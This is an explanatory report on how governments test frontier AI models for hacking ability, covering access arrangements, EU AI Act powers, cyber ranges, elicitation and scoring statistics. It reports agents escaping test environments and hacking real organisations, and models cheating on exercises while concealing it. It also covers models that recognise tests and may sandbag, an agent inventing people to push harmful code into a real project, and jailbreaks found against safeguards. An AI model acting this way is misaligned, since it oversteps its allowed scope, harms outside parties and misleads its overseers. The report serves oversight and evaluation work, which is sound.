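The right level of access depends on what the tester wants to learn. To find out whether a product's filters stop customers from getting help with hacking, a tester should use the product as customers do, because reducing the safeguards would spoil the test. Reduced safeguards are useful for measuring the model's underlying ability.

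Models' written reasoning received little attention in the 2024 argument, because models that work through a problem at length before answering became common only later. Several companies show customers only a summary of this reasoning. A tester who can read all of it may see that the model misread the exercise, gave up early or suspected a test, any of which changes what a low score means. Written reasoning is an incomplete record of how the model reached its answer, so reasoning that shows none of these signs is weak evidence that the model was trying.

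Fine-tuning is another way to address the same doubt. It is one form of *elicitation*, the use of prompts, tools, computing budget and training to bring out a model's full ability. If training on a few hundred worked examples takes a model from poor to good at hacking, most of the ability was probably there already, and an attacker who got hold of the weights could bring it out too.

Weights carry the greatest security risk, but a tester can use them without taking a copy away. Casper and colleagues suggested that developers let auditors run calculations on the weights remotely through a controlled connection, or work in a secure room on the developer's premises. Contracts can add penalties for leaks. These protections reduce the risk of theft, although a controlled connection also limits auditors to the calculations the developer has chosen to support.

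### Access since 2024

Government testers now get much more than the black-box access of early 2024. Their 2025 arrangements included access to models with reduced safeguards, internal guidance and, according to CyberScoop, training data. Anthropic concluded from that work that deeper access helped government teams find more sophisticated vulnerabilities. In May 2026, NIST wrote that developers "frequently" supplied models with safeguards reduced or removed. METR, which is not a public body, had more access to documents and staff than government testers did during its months inside Anthropic.

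There is much less public evidence of governments getting the other levels of access. NIST's announcement of the May agreements covers reduced safeguards and classified testing, but does not mention fine-tuning, hidden reasoning or weights. CAISI may have access to some of these under unpublished terms.

Casper and colleagues recommended that auditors always disclose what access they had, because a difference in access alone can lead two tests of the same model to different conclusions. A finding that a model could not do something is much stronger after testers have fine-tuned the model than after a week of ordinary queries.

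### What an agreement cannot guarantee

Voluntary access has advantages. A company that wants the test to succeed will lend engineers, explain odd results and build special versions of its model. It may also reveal more to a body that cannot fine it. Most of the deep access described above was voluntary.

The weakness of voluntary access is that a developer can stop providing it or withhold the model that matters most. Anthropic has reportedly decided not to give UK AISI one of its models, and the bills in Congress that would compel developers to cooperate have not passed. In the spring, the EU wanted to examine Claude Mythos Preview but could not yet require access. Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported in May that Commission officials were travelling to San Francisco to learn about the model and ask Anthropic to make it available to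 the EU.

### What the European Commission can demand

Since August, the European Commission has been able to use legal powers, as well as persuasion, to get access to models. The Commission's *Article 92* sets out two situations in which its AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model under the EU's AI Act. The first is when the office needs to check that a developer is obeying the Act and the information it has requested is not enough. The second is when it is investigating "systemic risks", the Act's term for large-scale harms such as serious cyberattacks or loss of control over AI, particularly after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. The office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about internal tests and safeguards before it asks for the model.

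The practical rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which the Commission adopted in July. Its access decision has to name the technical means and a deadline, and can set a minimum speed so that a developer cannot comply with an unusably slow connection. The Commission can ask for:

- queries through an API, the interface that software uses to communicate with a model
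- internal access, up to and beyond "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider"
- source code and model weights
- the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change its state while it runs.

The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission cannot demand weights without a reason tied to that purpose. But the list is broader than anything CAISI has announced.

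The Commission can also make a developer switch off the logs that would record what the testers do. This keeps the test questions secret and makes it harder for a company to prepare its model for them. But those logs might also reveal that somebody had stolen a tester's login, so without them the Commission would have to monitor the testers' accounts itself.

The Commission may appoint outside experts to run the evaluation. When judging their independence, it must consider shared ownership, staff or resources, and any contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months. This could be awkward because many of the people who know how to test frontier models have worked with the companies. The Commission would have to weigh relationships such as METR's arrangement with Anthropic this autumn, though the rule does not automatically exclude such experts.

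A developer risks a fine if it deliberately or negligently refuses access, supplies misleading information or breaks the Act's other rules. The maximum under the European Commission's *Article 101* is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious harm. Before fining a company, it must give the company at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings.

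The Commission plans to start with informal technical discussions, which it calls its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and to use compulsion only where those discussions are insufficient. The European system is therefore closer to the American and British ones than the law suggests, but developers dealing with the Commission know that it can resort to compulsion if they stop cooperating.

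### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers, describes the office's earlier approach as "very cooperative" and thinks the office now expects companies to have their documents ready.

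Two incidents that summer gave the AI Office something specific to ask about. An OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, also during testing. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, October 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the office's requests to developers covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models.

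*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked the two companies for more information about how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to go further, with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They objected that the most demanding duties in the Act rest on what developers declare about themselves. That is a fair objection to a written inquiry, because a company's answer about a test environment is still its own description of it.

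Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open that month or slip to January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced any formal proceedings, and reports of the plan relied on unnamed sources.

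### Does the Act cover a company's own tests?

The companies have a serious legal defence. Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service, and both incidents happened during tests. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis for the think tank cep, Küsters concludes that the Hugging Face attack probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules for this reason.

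One reply, from Apollo Research, is that releasing a system internally can count as putting it into service, in which case the exemption ends when staff start to use the model for their work. That could matter a great deal, since OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 in-house for about six months before its release. But Apollo accepts that activities before any deployment, internal or external, remain exempt, so its argument does not cover a model that has only been tested. The exemption's wording also does not clearly protect tests of a model that is already on sale.

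The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested another route, which is to treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. The Act partly supports this, because developers must notify the Commission once they know they are building one of the most advanced models, so at least one duty begins before release. This looks like the Commission's most useful argument, because it concerns how the company managed danger and depends less on the exact status of the model that escaped. The Commission would still have to explain why a duty to assess risks applies despite an exemption for "any research, testing or development activity".

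The answer also affects which models the Commission can test. Its power to evaluate applies to "general-purpose AI models", and the definition reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92* excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. If the companies' reading is right, the Commission has strong powers over released models, but it is doubtful that those powers extend to the unreleased models that CAISI and UK AISI get access to by asking. A developer could then comply fully with the law and still prevent the Commission from testing its most capable model.

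### Open-weight models

Testers don't need to negotiate access once a developer publishes a model's weights, because they can download them without the developer knowing. Secret tests are also simpler, because the model can run on a classified computer with no connection to the developer. CAISI has published an evaluation of open-weight models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. However, testers must supply the computing power, which is considerable for the largest models, and they learn little about the training data or the developer's controls.

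The main drawback of relying on an open model's published weights is that attackers can start work on them the same day as the government. Before publication, the weights are as private as any other model's, so a tester still needs the developer's cooperation or a legal power to see them. Private feedback also achieves much less after publication, because the developer can use it only to improve the next version.

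## How do government testers measure a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks?

Testers can quiz a model quickly, but the results reveal little about real attacks. A realistic simulation reveals more but takes much more work to build and interpret. Since 2023, AISI has moved towards realism, from probing models in chat to isolated hacking exercises, and then to simulated attacks with many steps.

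### From quiz questions to whole networks

The simplest test is a list of questions, such as how a network protocol works or what kind of flaw a few lines of code contain. A program marks hundreds of answers and calculates the percentage correct. In 2024, AISI described its own experience with such tests and called them a common way to assess models quickly. A model that fails is unlikely to manage a serious attack, but passing is much weaker evidence that it could. Hacking consists largely of trying something, seeing it fail and working out why, which a quiz doesn't involve.

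Isolated exercises require the model to act, and most use "capture the flag", a format from hacking competitions. The model gets a small target system, some tools and a set of rules, and has to find a hidden string of characters called the flag. To reach it, the model may have to break into a web application or work out what a compiled program does. Scoring is easy to automate because the model either produces the right string or doesn't.

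AISI also uses these exercises to estimate a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model can complete with a given reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. AISI timed experts on more than a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It then uses a model's success rates across all the tasks to calculate the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes.

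A time horizon is easier to interpret than a percentage of puzzles solved, but its accuracy depends on the human times used to calculate it, and other experts might have been faster or slower. The estimates are least reliable for long tasks, because only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more and AISI has few human timings for those. By May 2026 the best models were solving nearly all six, so AISI could no longer use the tasks to measure the limit of their ability.

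Even a hard exercise leaves out much of an attack, because the tester has already chosen the target and made sure it contains a flaw. When a model searches for vulnerabilities in real code, there is no guarantee that it has one to find. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a set of such tests called FrontierCyber, from Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models. The model gets real software or hardware and a concrete security objective, and its score is the share of objectives it reaches at each of four difficulty levels. These levels only roughly match how hard the objectives are for a model, since GPT-6 Astra reached 39% of the "Hard" objectives but only 30% of the "Medium" ones.

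These tests are harder to mark because there is no answer key for a flaw that nobody knew about. An expert may have to check whether a reported flaw exists and whether an attacker could use it. This is easier when the testers run the system being tested. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which its staff had models search the institute's own cloud platform for configuration mistakes. These tests leave out the rest of the attack, including the many steps between finding a flaw in one program and controlling a company's network.

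A cyber range tests whether a model can combine separate skills to carry out a full attack. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers UK AISI's first two ranges. The Last Ones is the 32-step attack on a corporate network that UK AISI used to test GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, and Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In both, the model starts with access to a small network and works towards a goal without human help. Testers record how often it reaches the goal and how many steps it completes. The step count lets them compare models even when none finishes. In The Last Ones, a model that stops at step 22 is far ahead of one that stops at step three, although neither has taken over the network.

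Both of those ranges have a planned route and no defenders. UK AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, is harder. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), UK AISI built it with SpecterOps, a US security company, and the National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design. The range imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research areas and automated protection on its machines. The testers told the models to gain administrative control of the research area and gave them no other guidance. Nobody planted a way in, so there is no official list of steps to count, and the main result is whether a run succeeds.

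A range still leaves out a lot, including most of the clutter of a real organisation. It also measures whether a model can carry out an attack alone, not how much the model would help a person who already knows how to hack.

### How the set-up changes the score

A model can get very different scores on the same test, depending on the tools, number of attempts, amount of computing power and safeguards that testers choose. How testers set up the model, known as elicitation, therefore matters as much as which test they use.

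A language model alone only produces text. It needs a *scaffold* to attack anything. This is software that lets the model run commands, see the results and keep track of a long task. UK AISI uses a simple scaffold for its time-horizon estimates and accepts that this lowers the scores, though an attacker might use a better one. Human attackers can download software and look things up online, so AISI used to routinely allow models internet access in its cyber tests.

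Testers usually measure the computing budget in tokens, the chunks of text, often shorter than a word, that a model reads and writes. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, each at several budgets. Scores on the ranges rose "log-linearly", meaning that each tenfold increase in the budget added roughly the same amount to the score. The researchers saw no sign of the gains levelling off. A model that fails a task at one budget might therefore succeed for someone willing to spend more.

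AISI caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens when it estimates time horizons, but allows up to 100 million on its ranges. GPT-5.5 could not reliably solve one of the six longest exercises under the 2.5-million-token cap, but solved that exercise on every attempt without the cap. On Zero Energy, the median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times the cap.

AISI keeps the low cap to compare new models with old ones, and because recent models do so well without it that their time horizons become impossible to calculate. That is reasonable for tracking progress, but a government worried about a well-funded attacker also needs results from tests with a high cap. AISI found in 2026 that raising the caps changed how fast the most capable models seemed to be improving.

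Safeguards can hide an increase in ability. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of test requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet Irregular found that Astra outperformed Sol on all three of its sets of hacking tests. Someone who tested only the commercial versions could have mistaken more frequent refusals for weaker skills. UK AISI switched off the cyber safeguards for Zero Energy.

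Elicitation has no natural stopping point, because another prompt or a larger budget might always improve the model's score. AISI published a structured protocol for elicitation experiments in July 2025 to make the search for improvements more systematic. Even after a careful search, a poor score is better evidence about the test set-up than about the limit of the model's ability.

### What ten attempts can show

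Models do not behave identically each time, so testers repeat the same task. They often report *pass@k*, the chance that a model succeeds at least once in k attempts. If it succeeded in c of n attempts, the usual estimate is:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts that all failed. Dividing the second by the first gives the share of selections that contain no success. Subtracting that from 1 gives the share with at least one success.

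The first version of Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts at The Last Ones. There are 45 ways to choose two of those ten attempts, and 21 of the pairs contain only failures. The estimated chance of at least one success in two attempts is therefore 1 − 21/45, or about 53%. For five attempts, it is 92%. The same ten runs could be reported as 30%, 53% or 92%, so readers need to know k, the number of attempts counted, to compare scores.

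The most relevant k depends on the attacker. A criminal who attacks thousands of companies can tolerate many failures, while a spy targeting one well-guarded network may get only one try before being noticed.

Ten attempts also leave a lot of uncertainty about the true success rate. A common way to express it is the 95% Wilson interval, which works fairly well for small samples. If p is the observed success rate and z is 1.96, the interval is:

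[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For three successes in ten, this gives a range from about 11% to 60%. The newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded six times in ten, which gives a range from about 31% to 83%. The ranges overlap a great deal. By Fisher's exact test, two equally able models would differ by at least this much about 37% of the time. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which gave AISI a better reason to think it was stronger.

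A model that fails a task in all ten test attempts may still be able to complete it. If its true success rate is p, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1−p)¹⁰, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 26%. The true success rate could therefore be as high as about 26% (a one-sided 95% bound). At that rate, an attacker who tried 20 times would almost certainly succeed at least once.

The same reasoning applies to perfect scores. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the Zero Energy range in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in 11, and an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. Twelve successes in 12 runs imply a true success rate of at least about 78%, which is high enough that the exact figure hardly matters.

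These calculations treat the runs as independent repeats of one test. More runs would give a better estimate of how often a model beats that range, but testers need a greater variety of ranges to learn how it would do against a hospital or a bank. The problem is smaller for a set of many exercises. There, AISI recalculates its time horizons on random resamples of both the tasks and the runs, so its error bars also reflect luck in the choice of tasks. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), written for NIST, discusses the wider use of statistical models in AI evaluation.

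### Leaked answers and missing defenders

None of these statistics is reliable if the model saw the answers in training, and the internet text used to train models can include solutions to published exercises. Testers can partly check for this by writing new questions. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on OpenAI's results, notes that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting known vulnerabilities, but 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. Prior exposure to the answers may not explain the whole gap, since the newer flaws may also have been harder. Even so, the original score alone would have greatly overstated how well the model handles flaws it has not seen before.

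Private tests such as UK AISI's ranges reduce this risk, but they become harder to keep private each time testers run them on a developer's servers. A model with internet access can also look for a published solution during the test.

The lack of defenders is a bigger problem for ranges. Zorz, citing UK AISI's own caveats, reports that no human or AI security team responded to the intrusions even on Zero Energy. The testers had to turn off one Windows protection because it worked badly with the range's virtual machines, and the systems lacked the latest security updates. The network was small, with no real users and no cloud services, whereas most organisations now rely on the cloud.

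A configuration mistake also gave the models an unintended advantage, because they could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. This makes the result less impressive, but the mistake cannot have made the task easy, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed the same range every time.

Other limitations probably made the scores too low. UK AISI thinks a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human steering the model could raise them. Errors in opposite directions can't easily be added up, so the safest conclusion is only that the models can take over a small, fairly well-protected network when no one is actively defending it.

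AISI wrote in May 2026 that it was working on adding active defences to its tests, which would address the most obvious gap. But human defenders get tired, learn from earlier attacks and react differently from day to day, so two models might not face the same test. Tests with automated defenders are easier to repeat, but those defenders may not catch the same things a person would.

### Models that cheat

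A model can also find the flag without doing the hacking the exercise was supposed to measure. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as going outside a task's scope, or doing something the rules forbid, to reach the goal by an unintended shortcut. The word does not imply that the model meant to deceive anyone.

The study used capture-the-flag exercises with a defined scope and rules, and nobody prompted the models to cheat. Another language model read the full record of each run, including the tested model's reasoning and actions, and flagged any cheating. AISI revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on examples people found by hand to estimate how many it missed. Because the monitor may have missed other cases, AISI treats its results as lower bounds.

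All five models tried to cheat in some runs. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* puts the number of runs at 475 for each model. The rates, as The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports them, were:

| Model | Runs with a detected attempt to cheat |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
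| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

If the runs were independent, the 95% Wilson interval would be about 11.3% to 17.5% for GPT-5.4 and 5.7% to 10.6% for Mythos Preview. The highest and lowest rates therefore probably differ by more than chance, but the order of the models in between is uncertain. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more, and thinks how developers train their models matters a great deal.

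Some models searched the internet for solutions. Others attacked systems that were not the target, including the one they were running on, or probed the testing software for the answer. In one case, AISI had accidentally set an impossible task. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI thinks it could have worked against less secure systems.

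These rates count all attempts to cheat, including failed ones. AISI checks the records behind its published capability results by hand, and to the best of its knowledge no model has raised its reported score by cheating. These checks make the scores more credible, but reviewers may have missed some cheating.

Asking the models whether they had cheated did not work well as a check. They didn't consistently admit it, and they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. Reading their written reasoning did not work much better. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning at all for 87% of its cheating actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases. Sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this part of the study because it did not have full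 access to their reasoning, which shows how limited access weakens a test.

CAISI has also found agents using their tools to cheat, and it built an AI tool to search the records of its past evaluations for cheating. These checks take time, and AISI warns that faster release schedules could pressure outside testers to skip them. AISI also notes that cheating seriously affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

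Testers' mistakes can contribute to agents going beyond the exercise, as they did in July in the UK AISI test that affected real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* counts ten runs out of 122, across seven models, in which this happened. In some runs, an error in the instructions had led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules, but agents sometimes went beyond the exercise even with correct instructions. The testers had also not told the agents to avoid using the internet against real people, because earlier models had not seemed to need this warning.

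UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute had resumed most of its evaluation work by 1 October, with tighter limits on internet access, monitoring of tests as they run, and changes to test design. Limiting internet access makes the tests safer and closes off one way to cheat, but it also removes a tool that real attackers have, so scores from before and after the change may not be strictly comparable.

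### Models that recognise a test

A test is less informative if the model detects that it is being tested. In April 2026, AISI reported an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, inside a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) on the institute's research platform. Staff had taken some precautions to hide where the agent was running, but it identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

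A model that detects it is being tested can distort the result in two ways. It might deliberately perform below its ability, which researchers call *sandbagging*, if it predicts that a high score would lead to restrictions. The test would then underestimate its ability. Or it might attack more freely than it would in the real world because it treats everything on the network as simulated. This matters less for measuring ability, since a model that takes over a simulated network has still demonstrated the skill, but it would mislead anyone trying to predict how the model behaves in normal use.

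Telling the two apart is difficult even afterwards. AISI could not be certain when the agents in its July incident understood that their actions were real, or how far they thought they were in a fictional scenario. It had already run a study comparing ten methods of detecting sandbagging. A lifelike range with untidy details should give a model fewer clues, but a simulated company will always lack some things a real one has, such as years of employee emails. Testers can get stronger evidence by looking for odd patterns, such as failing easy tasks after solving harder ones of the same kind, and by fine-tuning the model to see whether its score suddenly jumps.

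### Shared practices and unseen questions

Two government bodies could get different results for the same model only because they used different settings. The International Network has tried to reduce this problem by agreeing on methods. In February 2026 it published key practices and open questions for automated evaluations, which are tests that a program can run and score. According to NIST, this preliminary consensus came out of a December 2025 meeting in San Diego and reflected much of CAISI's work, including a draft guide to automated evaluations.

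The Network completed its first full guidance document in July. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes four parts, each of which addresses a different source of bad measurements:

- Testers should define what they want to find out and choose a suitable test. This guards against impressive scores on tests that have little to do with the question.
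- They should keep results comparable, both in how they run the model and in how they score its answers.
- They should improve their elicitation over several rounds, so that a weak set-up doesn't make a model look weaker than it is.
- They should keep proper records and look for faults, which helps to catch broken tasks and makes cheating easier to find.

The guidance is mainly for third-party evaluators and builds on NIST's own guidance. Agreeing on settings will not make an undefended range realistic or stop a model from recognising a test. The members plan more work on agents and also have to decide how much to publish. Canada's institute argues for being as open as possible about a test's purpose and method, while withholding dangerous data and details of ways past safeguards. Withholding the questions also helps keep them out of training data, but it makes the test harder for outsiders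 to repeat. France's institute suggests first establishing what decision the work is for and which results would change it, and starting with light tests when resources are short.

NIST deals with leaked questions differently, by keeping the test data from everyone except the body running the test. In July, NIST (2026) launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a platform for testing models on unpublished data. An outside organisation supplies a task and a dataset that nobody else can access. Developers submit models, and NIST runs all of them on the same data with the same scoring. The organisation learns how leading models handle its task, and developers learn how their models compare with others. Participation is voluntary.

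AITE does not yet help to measure hacking. Its first three tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, and it started with results from only one model. NIST (2026) plans to expand it in four phases to perhaps hundreds of tasks, with a public leaderboard that includes measures of uncertainty. NIST also wants to make the platform secure enough for some sensitive but unclassified government data. Cyber exercises could fit this design if they had clear scores, but a cyber range on which an agent works for many hours would need much more than a hidden dataset.

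UK AISI's October guidance addresses the timing of tests. Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, describes it as a response to gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate their models. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AISI, 2026) argues that rapid progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk, especially as risks now arise earlier, during development. It sets out the technical practices and controls that AISI considers most urgent. AISI hopes these will later inform formal standards but does not want to make them compulsory. Even a realistic test shortly before launch comes too late to prevent harm that a model does during development or government testing.

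## What have government tests found, and what changed as a result?

Government testers have found serious flaws in AI products, and developers have fixed many of them. There is much less public evidence that a test result has changed whether a company released a model or who got access to it.

### Flaws found and fixed in 2025

The quickest documented repair followed CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI had early access to the product, which helped it learn how the system worked. It then attacked the released version and found two flaws that, combined with a hijacking technique, let an attacker take over another user's agent about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report. Testing that ended at launch would have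 missed these flaws. CAISI also used ChatGPT Agent to help find them, as attackers could have done.

UK AISI tested the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping people misuse biology. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports between May and August 2025. In response, OpenAI changed its software, changed how it enforced its policies, and retrained parts of its classifiers. Several flaws came from the way OpenAI had configured the product, which let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. AISI found these flaws by testing the whole product, and a test of the model alone would probably have missed them.

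AISI worked under much easier conditions than a real attacker would. OpenAI let AISI's testers read the safety monitor's written reasoning and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. Even so, by the end of the work, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal attack on the full system, and developing one set off many warnings. An ordinary user trying this would probably have lost their account before finding such an attack. OpenAI reports that AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger.

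The US and UK governments tested the classifiers that protected Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that testers got past early versions with hidden instructions, disguised harmful requests, and requests broken into innocent-looking pieces. Anthropic patched some of these weaknesses and improved its detection of others. It rebuilt the safeguard architecture in response to a universal jailbreak, because a patch would have stopped that attack but not related ones. The testers also built a system that improved attacks automatically. It had recently turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one, and Anthropic was still working on its response when it published the account.

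Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms the deep access but, like NIST, leaves the findings to the companies' posts. Neither company published success rates for the same attacks before and after its repairs. The companies also chose which flaws to describe, although they seem unlikely to have invented a flaw that let an attacker take over a customer's agent just for publicity.

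It is also hard to know how much governments contributed to the improvement. OpenAI ran more than 5,000 hours of other tests on its biological safeguards, and Anthropic pays members of the public for reports of flaws. Some of the people involved might have found the same problems later. The attack on ChatGPT Agent is the finding that others were most likely to miss, because it needed skills in both conventional hacking and machine learning.

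Safeguards remained vulnerable after the repairs. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique called Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The September 2025 accounts, read alone, could easily have given the impression that the main problems were under control.

### UK AISI's tests of Mythos and later models

Tests of hacking ability help governments and defenders know what to expect, but they usually don't identify anything for the developer to fix. The best-known example is UK AISI's testing of Claude Mythos Preview before its deployment. The model scored 73% on AISI's expert exercises over five attempts at each, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt.

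The first version of Mythos Preview never finished Cooling Tower, AISI's industrial range. That failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment, because the model got stuck in the office-computing part of the network and hardly reached the equipment. A newer version finished the range in three of ten attempts. It also solved the six longest isolated exercises every time, even under AISI's low token cap.

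From such results, AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of hacking tasks the best models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, which implies almost sixfold growth in a year rather than nearly threefold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted.

The February estimate rests on few models and few long tasks, but the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI removed any one model. METR found a doubling time of 4.2 months using a different set of software tasks. In May, AISI could not say whether the two new models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. Results since then make a one-off jump less likely. In April, no model had beaten the industrial range, which has no defences, but by 1 December GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the much harder Zero Energy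 range in all 12 attempts.

UK AISI's most alarming finding came from a summer hacking exercise that went wrong. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5. In one case, an agent tried to slip harmful code into a real open-source project and invented people to persuade its maintainer. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. AISI had switched off the developer's cyber safeguards, so the exercise doesn't show how often the versions customers use would do this.

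Still, it revealed a tendency that a score on a range would not. AISI then looked for similar behaviour elsewhere, and in September it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised supply-chain attacks (attacks through software that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. In Anthropic's own test, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic warned that this test does not predict real-world behaviour. Ticong notes that a separate review of AISI's records was still unfinished.

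Anthropic then released Mythos 5.1 without letting UK AISI test it first. Nobody has said publicly whether this was connected to the summer's incident. Anthropic had earlier paused some outside cyber evaluations, but the decision might also be explained by the model's limited release, which at the time covered only selected American organisations. Later in September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that the institute would not get access to new models from either company. OpenAI cannot have stopped cooperating altogether, since AISI's December results cover GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off. But AISI's published results on Anthropic's models do not include Mythos 5.1.

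### How CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones

CAISI's most detailed public results on named models are for Chinese models. It published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025. Later that year it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI had released on 6 November. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, though behind the leading American ones. It was only a modest improvement on the earlier DeepSeek V3.1, especially in hacking and mathematics.

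CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro followed on 1 May 2026. According to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, CAISI combined nine widely used public benchmarks with PortBench, an internal test in which models translate command-line tools from one programming language to another. The public benchmarks cover cybersecurity, coding, mathematics, natural sciences and abstract reasoning.

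To put models on one scale, CAISI uses a method inspired by item response theory, which comes from educational testing. A plain average treats all questions alike and is hard to use when two models have taken different tests. Item response theory estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together, so that success on a hard task counts for more. On CAISI's scale for cyber ability, 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. In the simplest version of such a model:

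odds of success = 10^((ability − difficulty) / 400)

Suppose one model solves a task half the time, so its odds of success are one to one. A model 400 points stronger has odds of ten to one and solves the task about 91% of the time. On a harder task that the first model solves 10% of the time, the stronger model succeeds about 53% of the time.

The method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. If a Chinese model is good at mathematics and poor at hacking, a general score will hide the difference that matters most to a security agency. The score also depends on the choice of tests. Developers may have trained their models on public benchmarks, and outsiders cannot check an internal one such as PortBench.

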